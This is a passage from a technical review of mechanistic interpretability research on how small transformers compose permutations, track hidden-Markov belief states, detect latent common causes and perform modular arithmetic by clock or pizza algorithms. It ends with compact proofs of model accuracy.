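| Sequential | grows by a fixed amount per layer | accuracy rises linearly with depth | rises with the state probe or stays flat |
| Parallel | short until a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | perfect from a fixed layer | perfect from a fixed layer |
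| Associative | doubles at each layer | accuracy doubles at each layer | rises with the state probe or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | doubles if the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence from an early layer | accuracy doubles at each layer | perfect from an early layer |

Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, which they fine-tuned on the task. Every trained model they describe in detail had either the associative signature or the parity-associative signature, and patching and probing always gave the same classification. Both signatures appeared with three objects and with five. Changing only the order of the training data could change which signature a model developed.

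In the parity-associative models, patching located the computation of parity at about layers 3 to 5, while probes detected it slightly earlier, at around layer 2. From there on, a probe for the full state in the three-object task gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had excluded the three orders of the wrong parity and had no further information about the state. These models showed the doubling pattern when the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. Comparing these pairs with pairs of different parity gives strong evidence for two separate computations, because a single scan would treat both kinds of pair alike.

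Some heads in the early layers of these models attended mostly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The top scores were 90.1% and 86.4% in a three-object parity-associative model, and 83.6% and 80.6% in a five-object one. No head in the corresponding associative models scored above 5.9%. These scores measure attention patterns, so they only suggest where the model counts odd permutations.

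Neither of the other two algorithms appeared. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising because a 12-layer model could follow it for only about a dozen permutations, and the training sequences had 100. The absence of a fully parallel solution is more informative, at least for three objects, because theory allows one in that case.

Li and colleagues stress that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient to establish that a model uses a given algorithm. Prefix patching replaces the whole residual stream at many positions, so it shows how far information has travelled by each layer but not which heads or neurons combine the permutations. They deliberately left the composition step in the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm vague because different runs learned different representations of the remaining information.

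The two kinds of model also behave differently. Both were nearly perfect up to some sequence length and then failed abruptly. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length, while parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences too long for them to get the state right. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Early in training, parity-associative models learned parity over the full 100 steps before they learned the states.

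### Steering a model toward one algorithm

GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether pretrained or not. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Model size made little difference.

Li and colleagues then tried to control which algorithm a model learned by adding a training stage before the permutation task. Models first trained to output only the parity of the product went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm. Randomly initialized models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents always learned the associative algorithm. These documents used the six permutations of three objects as their vocabulary, mixed according to four random "topics". A second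 set of topics gave the same result, but documents of uniformly random permutations did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. The random documents are a good control because they have the same length and vocabulary but no statistical structure to learn.

Li and colleagues also tried to encourage the associative algorithm by training five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100, because they expected parity to be less useful on short sequences. The attempt failed, with two models learning the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. All five had mastered both parity and state on sequences of 25, and the two kinds separated only while learning sequences of 50. The steering results therefore support the fairly specific claim that prior practice with parity favours the parity shortcut, but not a general theory of which algorithm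 training will select. They also rest on a proxy, since Li and colleagues classified these models by how they generalized to different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing signatures.

### Tracking a state that the model cannot see

In the permutation task, a model can compute the state exactly, but most sequences don't contain enough information to do so. A hidden Markov model is a simple process that generates such sequences. It has a hidden state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the token emitted at each step, whose probabilities depend on the hidden states.

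The best such an observer can do is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes's rule as each token arrives. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after token $z$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $z$. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities add up to one.

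The standard test case is Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, one matched to each state. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays where it is with probability $1-2x$. The new state then emits its matching token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Before seeing any token, an observer gives each state probability 1/3. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the first token raises the probability of its matching state to 0.60. If the same token comes again, the observer first allows for a possible move, which lowers the probability to 0.48, and then takes the new token into account, which raises it to 0.73.

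Since three probabilities that add up to one have only two degrees of freedom, each belief is a point in a triangle. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences produces an intricate fractal pattern, the belief-state geometry. Shai, Marzen and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear probe could recover this pattern from the residual stream of a transformer trained only to predict the next token of Mess3. This leaves open how the model gets there. Bayes's rule works through the tokens one at a time, each update starting from the last, whereas an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. (A transformer trained on many different Markov chains has the further problem of inferring which chain it is reading, the case studied in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.)

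### Bayes's rule under the constraints of attention

A first-layer attention head adds up contributions that each depend only on one token and on how much attention it gets. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, therefore replaced the chain of Bayesian updates with a sum of separate corrections:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right).$$

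Here $r_d$ is the constrained belief at position $d$, and $\pi$ is the belief before any token, which for Mess3 is 1/3 for each state. The product $\pi T^{|z_s}$ stands for the belief given token $z_s$ alone. Multiplying it by $T^{\,d-s}$, where $T$ is the transition matrix of the hidden states, accounts for the hidden-state transitions since that token appeared. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the token's correction to $\pi$.

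With the parameters used above, one token puts its favoured state at 0.60 under both rules. After two identical tokens, the constrained update gives 0.75 and Bayes's rule 0.73; after three, 0.83 and 0.79. The constrained rule overshoots because it adds each correction in full, however confident the belief already is. (Piotrowski and colleagues define $T^{|z}$ by normalizing each row of $T^{(z)}$ separately, which gives 0.52 after one token where Bayes's rule gives 0.60. For Mess3 this changes only the size of the resulting figure.)

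The formula leads to a prediction about attention. If a state has probability $p$ now, its probability after one unseen move is

$$(1-2x)\,p + x\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{3} + (1-3x)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

Each step therefore multiplies a token's correction by $1-3x$. If the head's value vectors supply the corrections, its attention to a token must fall by the same factor with each additional position of distance. At $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the relative weights are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The derivation also requires all value vectors for the same token to point in the same direction and the token's embedding to be parallel to them.

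When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. At $x = 0.5$ the hidden state changes at every step, so evidence that it was in state 1 at the previous step is evidence against state 1 now. The corrections therefore alternate in sign (1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125). A single head can't produce this alternation, because softmax attention is never negative and a head can't reverse a token's value vector according to distance. Two heads can produce it if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one attends to tokens at even distances while the other attends to tokens at odd distances.

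Piotrowski and colleagues checked these predictions in one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional residual streams. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle. Attention fell off at the predicted rate and depended little on which tokens were present. The activations after attention formed the fractal predicted by the constrained formula, which is visibly different from the Bayesian fractal that appeared only after the MLP. At $x = 0.5$, one-head models failed to form the right geometry and predicted less well, while two-head models formed it with the expected pair of opposed heads.

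However, the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the one predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why. The constrained geometry matched best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and diverged outside that range. The researchers also have no theory of how the MLP turns the constrained pattern into the Bayesian one, so the derivation covers only the attention part of the circuit.

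The attention result was not a fully blind prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues first saw that attention decayed by roughly $1-3x$ per position, which encouraged them to assume that the head implements the constrained update. The relations between attention, value vectors and embeddings then followed from the algebra, and a model is less likely to satisfy these by chance. The requirement for a second head is the best test of the theory, because it predicts which settings of the data a one-head model can't handle. This test changes the architecture, as the smeared-key experiment on induction heads does. Piotrowski and colleagues did not intervene on the activations of a trained model, so their results don't establish that the rest of the model uses the triangle in the residual stream.

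Longer training doesn't make the representation match exact Bayesian beliefs either. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times longer than Shai and colleagues did, and both the predictions and the probe's reconstruction of the beliefs kept improving. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually began to rise again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model is converging on a nearby representation that a finite transformer can express. The result is consistent with architectural constraints, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one run.

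### Causal tests of the belief geometry

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, November 2026) added the missing intervention. It tried to move the belief of Shai and colleagues' trained network from one point of the triangle to another by editing the activations along the directions that a probe reads from. It then measured the squared error between the model's next-token probabilities and those that the new belief implies.

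The ordinary least-squares probe recovered the triangle almost perfectly (error 0.00009), but steering with its directions had virtually no effect (intervention error 0.214). Emneby and colleagues then fitted ridge regression probes, which penalize large weights. The best of these decoded the beliefs about 40 times less accurately (error 0.0040), yet its intervention error was only 0.00195. A search that optimized the directions for their causal effect, ignoring how well they decode, lowered the intervention error only slightly, to 0.00188.

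The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the weight on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Consider an invented direction that hardly varies at all, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Its weight is 10 without a penalty and about 0.01 when $\lambda/n$ is 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the squared weight of the unpenalized probe. Such directions carry traces of the belief that help the probe, but the model makes no use of them.

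Testing the probe on new data would not have exposed the problem, because the unpenalized probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its intervention results, so the ridge probe's success isn't fully independent of the test. But they were choosing among about a dozen probes, each fitted only to decode, and the one they chose lay much closer to the causally optimized directions than the unpenalized probe did. The network does use a belief representation, but the version that looks most like the theory doesn't control the output. The directions that do control it give a visibly distorted triangle.

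### Discrete states or graded beliefs?

Since the process has a few discrete hidden states, we might expect a trained model to have a few matching discrete internal states. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The hidden states changed in the same way in every process, but the tokens revealed them clearly (easy), less clearly (medium) or barely (hard). Abdullah X trained five two-layer transformers at each difficulty level, and all 15 came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible prediction.

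X then sorted each model's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and counted how often the model went from one cluster to another. If the clusters are real internal states, these frequencies should resemble the true transition probabilities. The first intervention, a swap, replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and X compared how much the output changed in each case. The second, state forcing, replaced an activation with the average of a chosen cluster, and X compared the output with the token probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. All the figures below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ and are zero when they are identical.

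| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered transitions, trained model | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Same, untrained model | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Same, shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Swap: extra change from a different cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Forcing: error with no patch | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Forcing: error with the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
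| Forcing: error with a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

At the easy level, the untrained model's activations clustered by state nearly as well as the trained model's. Each token almost identifies the state at this level, so even random weights sort the activations by state. Probes for the Bayesian belief also worked just as well on the untrained model. Training clearly improved the recovered transitions only at the medium level, and the interventions worked there too, so that level provides the study's best evidence for learned internal states.

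At the hard level, the right cluster and a wrong one had practically the same effect. The models still predicted almost as well as possible, so they can't have needed four distinct states. An ideal observer identifies the hidden state only 38% of the time at this level, against 25% for guessing, and its belief nearly always remains spread over several states, so a graded belief is the more natural hypothesis. The hard level is also a weak test, because the four states have such similar token probabilities that an intervention has little to change. The error is only 0.039 before any patch.

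### Evidence for a hidden common cause

A stricter test is whether one intervention on a belief changes several predictions in the proportions that Bayes's rule requires. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, built a task for this test. The model reads groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the "parent", is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two are its "children", and each independently matches the parent with probability $p$. There are three such families, each with its own tokens and with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

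If the model has seen one child but not the parent, the log-odds that the parent has the same sign are $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Two children that agree give $2\lambda$, and two that disagree give 0. For $p = 0.8$, the odds are 4 to 1 after one child and 16 to 1 after two that agree. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 models, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. In one family, they never trained the models to predict the parent from both children, so a model could get this case right only by applying what it had learned from the other two families.

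In every model, one layer did nearly all of the useful attention. It roughly averaged the two tokens seen so far. Along one direction of the residual stream, the result was positive or negative depending on which way the children pointed, and zero if they disagreed. The average of two agreeing children is the same as the value for one child, so this direction could not distinguish $\lambda$ from $2\lambda$.

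The final layer normalization, the rescaling step before the unembedding, makes up most of the difference. Each token's embedding encodes its sign and which of the three roles it plays, and the three role vectors sum to zero. The average of two of them is therefore minus half of the third, which is shorter than any one of them. This makes the whole residual vector shorter after two tokens, and because normalization divides by the vector's size, the evidence about the parent comes out larger. The normalization is thus part of the computation here, although circuit analyses often set it aside.

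Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of the belief direction to the residual stream after the attention layer. If the direction encodes a belief about the parent, the prediction for the unseen second child must change too, by an amount that follows from the structure of the task:

$$\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda_{\text{child}}\right) = (2p-1)\,\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda_{\text{parent}}\right),$$

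where $\Lambda$ stands for log-odds. With $p = 0.8$, raising the parent's probability of being plus to 80% should put the second child at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The models followed this relation over the whole range of the intervention, most closely in the family with the strongest dependence. The same edit also had a larger effect on the parent's log-odds when two children had appeared, by about the factor that the normalization account predicts. A direction that merely raised the parent token's logit would pass neither check.

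In the withheld family, the models gave roughly the right log-odds after one child but fell short of $2\lambda$ after two. The residual vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other families, so the amplification was too weak. The mechanism thus accounts for the models' errors as well as their successes. The useful attention layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14, so a prediction that named a particular layer would have failed in many of them even though the algorithm was the same. (Other cases have more than one explanation that fits, which is a harder problem.)

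### Beliefs in more realistic settings

All these models were small, and their training data came from the process under study. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a larger model write ordinary-looking text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions, which were arranged in a ring. The direction switched at random between neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A probe for the ideal observer's belief about the current direction explained 49% of the variance, compared with 41% in a control model trained on text that jumped freely among the same eight directions. Most of the probe's success therefore comes from recognizing the directions, and only the remaining 8 percentage points suggest that the model learned how they follow one another. Jerpelea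 did not intervene on the trained transformer, so we don't know whether it uses either kind of information.

Pretrained language models can also predict sequences from a hidden Markov model they first see in the prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the algorithm that the 28-layer Qwen-3-1.7B uses. They probed for the quantities that several candidate algorithms would compute, then patched the corresponding part of the activation at the last position from one sequence into another. In the first three layers, the Bayesian belief was easy to decode on slowly changing, noisy processes, but patching did not change the prediction, even when they replaced the entire vector. Patching in later layers did change it. The early failure doesn't quite prove that the model ignores this information, because later layers can gather the evidence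 again from earlier positions, which were not patched.

The evidence about which algorithm the model uses was clearer. Statistics about the most recent token were easy to decode everywhere, but patching them had essentially no effect for the slow, noisy processes. Patching was most effective for a weighted combination of the last few tokens, with weights learned from the prompt. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model approximates Bayesian prediction from a limited window rather than carrying out the optimal step-by-step update. The linear version of the weighted combination has the same form as the constrained update, in which each recent token adds its own contribution.

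In OLMo-2-1B, another open model, the belief was again easy to decode, yet no patch produced the right prediction. Dai and colleagues present this as a second case of information the model holds but doesn't use. But OLMo was also worse at the task. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer reproduces the model's output for the other sequence, so if that patch fails, the model's ordinary predictions were already wrong. To distinguish an unused belief from generally poor prediction, we would have to compare the patched output with the model's own prediction for the other sequence, as well as with the Bayesian answer.

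## Modular arithmetic: rival algorithms and proof as a test

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number $p$, as hours do on a clock. It is useful for studying how much evidence an explanation needs, because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can check an explanation on every possible input. Researchers have described two main algorithms for it in trained networks. Both place the numbers on circles, and several of the usual tests don't distinguish between them.

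### Adding by rotation

Put the numbers 0 to 11 on a circle, 30° apart. To add 9 and 7, turn by 270° and then by 210°. The total of 480° is one full turn plus 120°, which is the position of 4. A network can do the same with coordinates. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The coordinates of the sum follow from two identities:

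$$\begin{aligned}\cos(w(a+b)) &= \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\ \sin(w(a+b)) &= \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)\end{aligned}$$

At $k=1$, 9 has the coordinates (0, −1) and 7 has (−0.87, −0.5). The identities give (−0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 120°. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ with a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

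The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87, and the gap shrinks as $p$ grows, to 0.0015 at $p = 113$. This is why networks need several frequencies. At $k=5$, adjacent numbers are 150° apart, so 3 and 5 score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both frequencies, 4 gets 2, 3 and 5 get 0, and the best wrong answers (2 and 6) get 1. The best wrong score therefore falls from 87% of the winning score to 50%.

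Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. They noticed that the weights and activations were periodic, worked out an algorithm that would explain this, and then tested it, so they did not predict the algorithm in advance. The model used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix that converts MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

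To confirm the account, they split the logits into frequencies and ablated them one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also ablated parts of the neurons' activity. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73). Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, each using one frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

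The same ablations showed that the circuit took shape well before grokking, the delayed jump in performance on new examples. The model memorized its training examples early but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely changed, but removing the key frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training data.

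These ablation results establish that the model depends on the five frequencies. They are weaker evidence about how it combines the two numbers, because a different algorithm can use the same circles.

### The pizza algorithm

The first two identities multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can compute such products because a head multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens without such products. They called the rotation algorithm the clock and described a rival, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

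Four pairs that sum to 4 modulo 12 show how it works:

| Pair | Angles | Midpoint: direction | Midpoint: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 7 | 270°, 210° | 240° | 0.87 |
| 10 + 6 | 300°, 180° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 330°, 150° | none | 0 |

The directions 60° and 240° lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. It can do this by doubling the angle, since 2 × 60° and 2 × 240° are both 120° after whole turns. Doubling requires only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

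$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The clock's logit is the second factor alone. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for 11 + 5, so every answer gets the same score, and the network must rely on other frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, making it equivalent to a network built only from MLP layers. Both had circular embeddings. When the researchers changed the weights to leave only one circle, the fixed-attention model's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the fixed-attention model reached 91.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 100%. The fixed-attention model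 also had three extra circles, arranged to work best for the pairs that the first three handled worst, and it reached 100% with all six.

They also trained models whose attention mixed the normal pattern with a constant one. As the share of normal attention grew, the models switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. This supports the explanation that attention lets models use the clock. But the comparison covers only the models with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these models used.

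### A good fit does not decide

A researcher who tries to identify a model's algorithm by fitting only the clock formula or only the pizza formula to its logits can get a good fit for the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on artificial logits generated from each formula. Each formula's terms explained 0.81 of the variance in the logits generated purely from the other.

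The figure follows from the formulas. They differ only by the factor $|\cos|$, whose average is $2/\pi$ and whose average square is 1/2, so their squared correlation is

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81.$$

Fitting both formulas and comparing them works better than fitting only one. In Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention model, when only one circle was left, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula 99%. Sager and colleagues measured how much adding the pizza terms improves a fit that already includes the clock terms. The improvement was 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, 0.001 for noise, and at most 0.0012 for the trained networks.

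The other decisive measure is distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues introduced. Let $L_{a,b}$ be the logit of the right answer for the inputs $a$ and $b$. Then

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{a,a+d}}{\text{standard deviation of all } L_{a,b}}.$$

The two formulas differ only in whether the right answer's logit depends on the difference $d$ between the inputs, and $q$ tests this. If the logit depends only on the difference, as in the pizza algorithm, it is constant for each $d$ and $q$ is 0. If the difference doesn't matter, $q$ is close to 1. The fixed-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary transformer 0.85. Sager and colleagues' networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990.

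Sager and colleagues trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31. Removing the six strongest of the 15 frequencies left accuracy at 19%, compared with 62% when six were removed at random as a matched control. The clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in these networks' logits, but it gave the right answer for every pair held out of training, so the unexplained variance has little to do with which answer gets the highest logit.

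It is surprising that feedforward networks used the clock here, when Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention model used the pizza. The way the numbers enter the network probably accounts for the difference. In the fixed-attention model, both numbers have the same embedding and the network receives only their average. A neuron tuned to one frequency therefore gets an input proportional to

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right),$$

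where $\phi$ is the neuron's phase. The factor that depends on $a-b$ is the same for every neuron, so adding neurons together doesn't remove it. Sager and colleagues' networks have separate weights for the two numbers. Each neuron can then have two different phases, the factor peaks at a different place in each neuron, and the differences can average out. Neither study tested this explanation. One could do so by giving the fixed-attention model separate weights for the two numbers, which should make the pizza pattern disappear.

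He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied feedforward networks with one hidden layer that add the two embeddings. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the pizza algorithm requires. Neurons with the same frequency had evenly spread phases, so their errors cancelled. The main term in the sum of ReLU neurons with these properties is the pizza formula. He, Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network, that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out largest and with its phases best aligned comes to dominate.

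| Study | Network | $p$ | How the two numbers enter | Formula that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | transformer | 113 | as separate tokens | clock |
| Zhong and colleagues | transformer | 59 | as separate tokens | clock |
| Zhong and colleagues | transformer with fixed attention | 59 | averaged | pizza |
| Sager and colleagues | feedforward | 31 | with separate weights | clock |
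| He and colleagues | feedforward | 23 | added together | pizza, by the algebra above |

The two types of network also differ in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that feedforward networks with one hidden layer learn about $p/2$ frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. The networks studied by He and colleagues used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used five of 56.

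### Composing group elements

The integers under modular addition form a group, a set whose elements combine under rules that include an identity (such as 0) and an inverse for every element. The permutations of five objects form another. If the clock is a special case of a general method, networks trained on other groups should use the corresponding version of it.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed such a method. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The proposed network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $z$ the score

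$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the clock's logit.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. The algorithm uses cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the set of 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 3. Each neuron corresponds to one coset, and its two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to that coset. Otherwise, the neuron fires and raises the logits of permutations outside the coset. Many neurons, each ruling out a different coset, together leave one answer.

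Both descriptions are true of the individual neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, explained why. Their feedforward networks with one hidden layer had learned small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, it can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit has one neuron, or a group of neurons that acts as one, for each pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ in the set $B$:

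$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b' \in B} b^T\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\,b^T\rho(x)\,a - a^T\rho(y)\,b'\,\right],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. Each neuron uses one representation, as the first account holds. Its response to $x$ depends only on which vector of the set $b$ moves to, so all permutations that move it to the same place get the same response. Those permutations form a coset, as the second account holds.

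The sum also shows how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts did not explain. Since the matrices only rearrange the set, we can relabel the vectors to show that the score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z$ is the right answer. In that case, the terms that would lower the score most are those with $b = b'$, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

This account explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the five-object group much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the group's representations, the order of how often networks learn them matches the size of these sets, not the dimension. The pattern was already known, so this is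 not a blind prediction, but neither earlier account had explained it.

Causal interventions had not settled the dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reported a series of interventions whose results fitted the coset account. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a model that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results did little to confirm it.

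### Multiplication in different coordinates

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to lack the simple structure of addition, because its spectrum appeared to use every frequency. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracked addition by how few frequencies dominated, but needed a different measure for multiplication, based on whether the weights favoured cosines or sines.

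Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that earlier researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. For a prime $p$, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of some fixed number $g$, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. Modulo 7, with $g=3$:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

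We can multiply 6 by 5 modulo 7 by adding their logarithms, 3 and 5. The sum is 8, which becomes 2 because logarithms wrap around at 6. The number whose logarithm is 2 is also 2, which is the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by running the addition algorithm on logarithms.

Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues' model to multiply modulo 113, and analyzed the embedding in both the usual order and logarithmic order. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 if a few dominate, was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in logarithmic order. Four frequencies stood out in logarithmic order, compared with none in the usual order. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency in logarithmic order, while none did in the usual order. The pattern appeared for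 ten primes and in about 80% of training runs at $p=113$. Because the theory fixes the logarithmic order in advance and leaves nothing to fit to the data, a sparse spectrum is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nguyen reports neither ablations nor distance irrelevance, so the evidence shows circular representations but not whether the model uses them to run the clock or the pizza algorithm. The account does make predictions that an ablation could test. The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, and logarithms wrap around at 112. The answers $c$ and $113-c$ always have logarithms that differ by 56, so the three even frequencies give them identical scores and only frequency 47 separates them. If the weaker frequencies contribute nothing, removing 47 should leave the model unable to choose between $c$ and $113-c$ but still able to rule out every other answer.

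### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof tests an explanation without requiring a choice of particular interventions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that takes a model's weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's true accuracy. Two trivial options are to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, or to output zero, which is always a valid bound and takes no computation. A good explanation should make it possible to compute a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

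The program may use the explanation to save work, but it can't assume the explanation is correct. The proof has to set any unexplained parts to whatever values would harm performance most, rather than to zero or their average. Gross and colleagues describe this as pessimal ablation.

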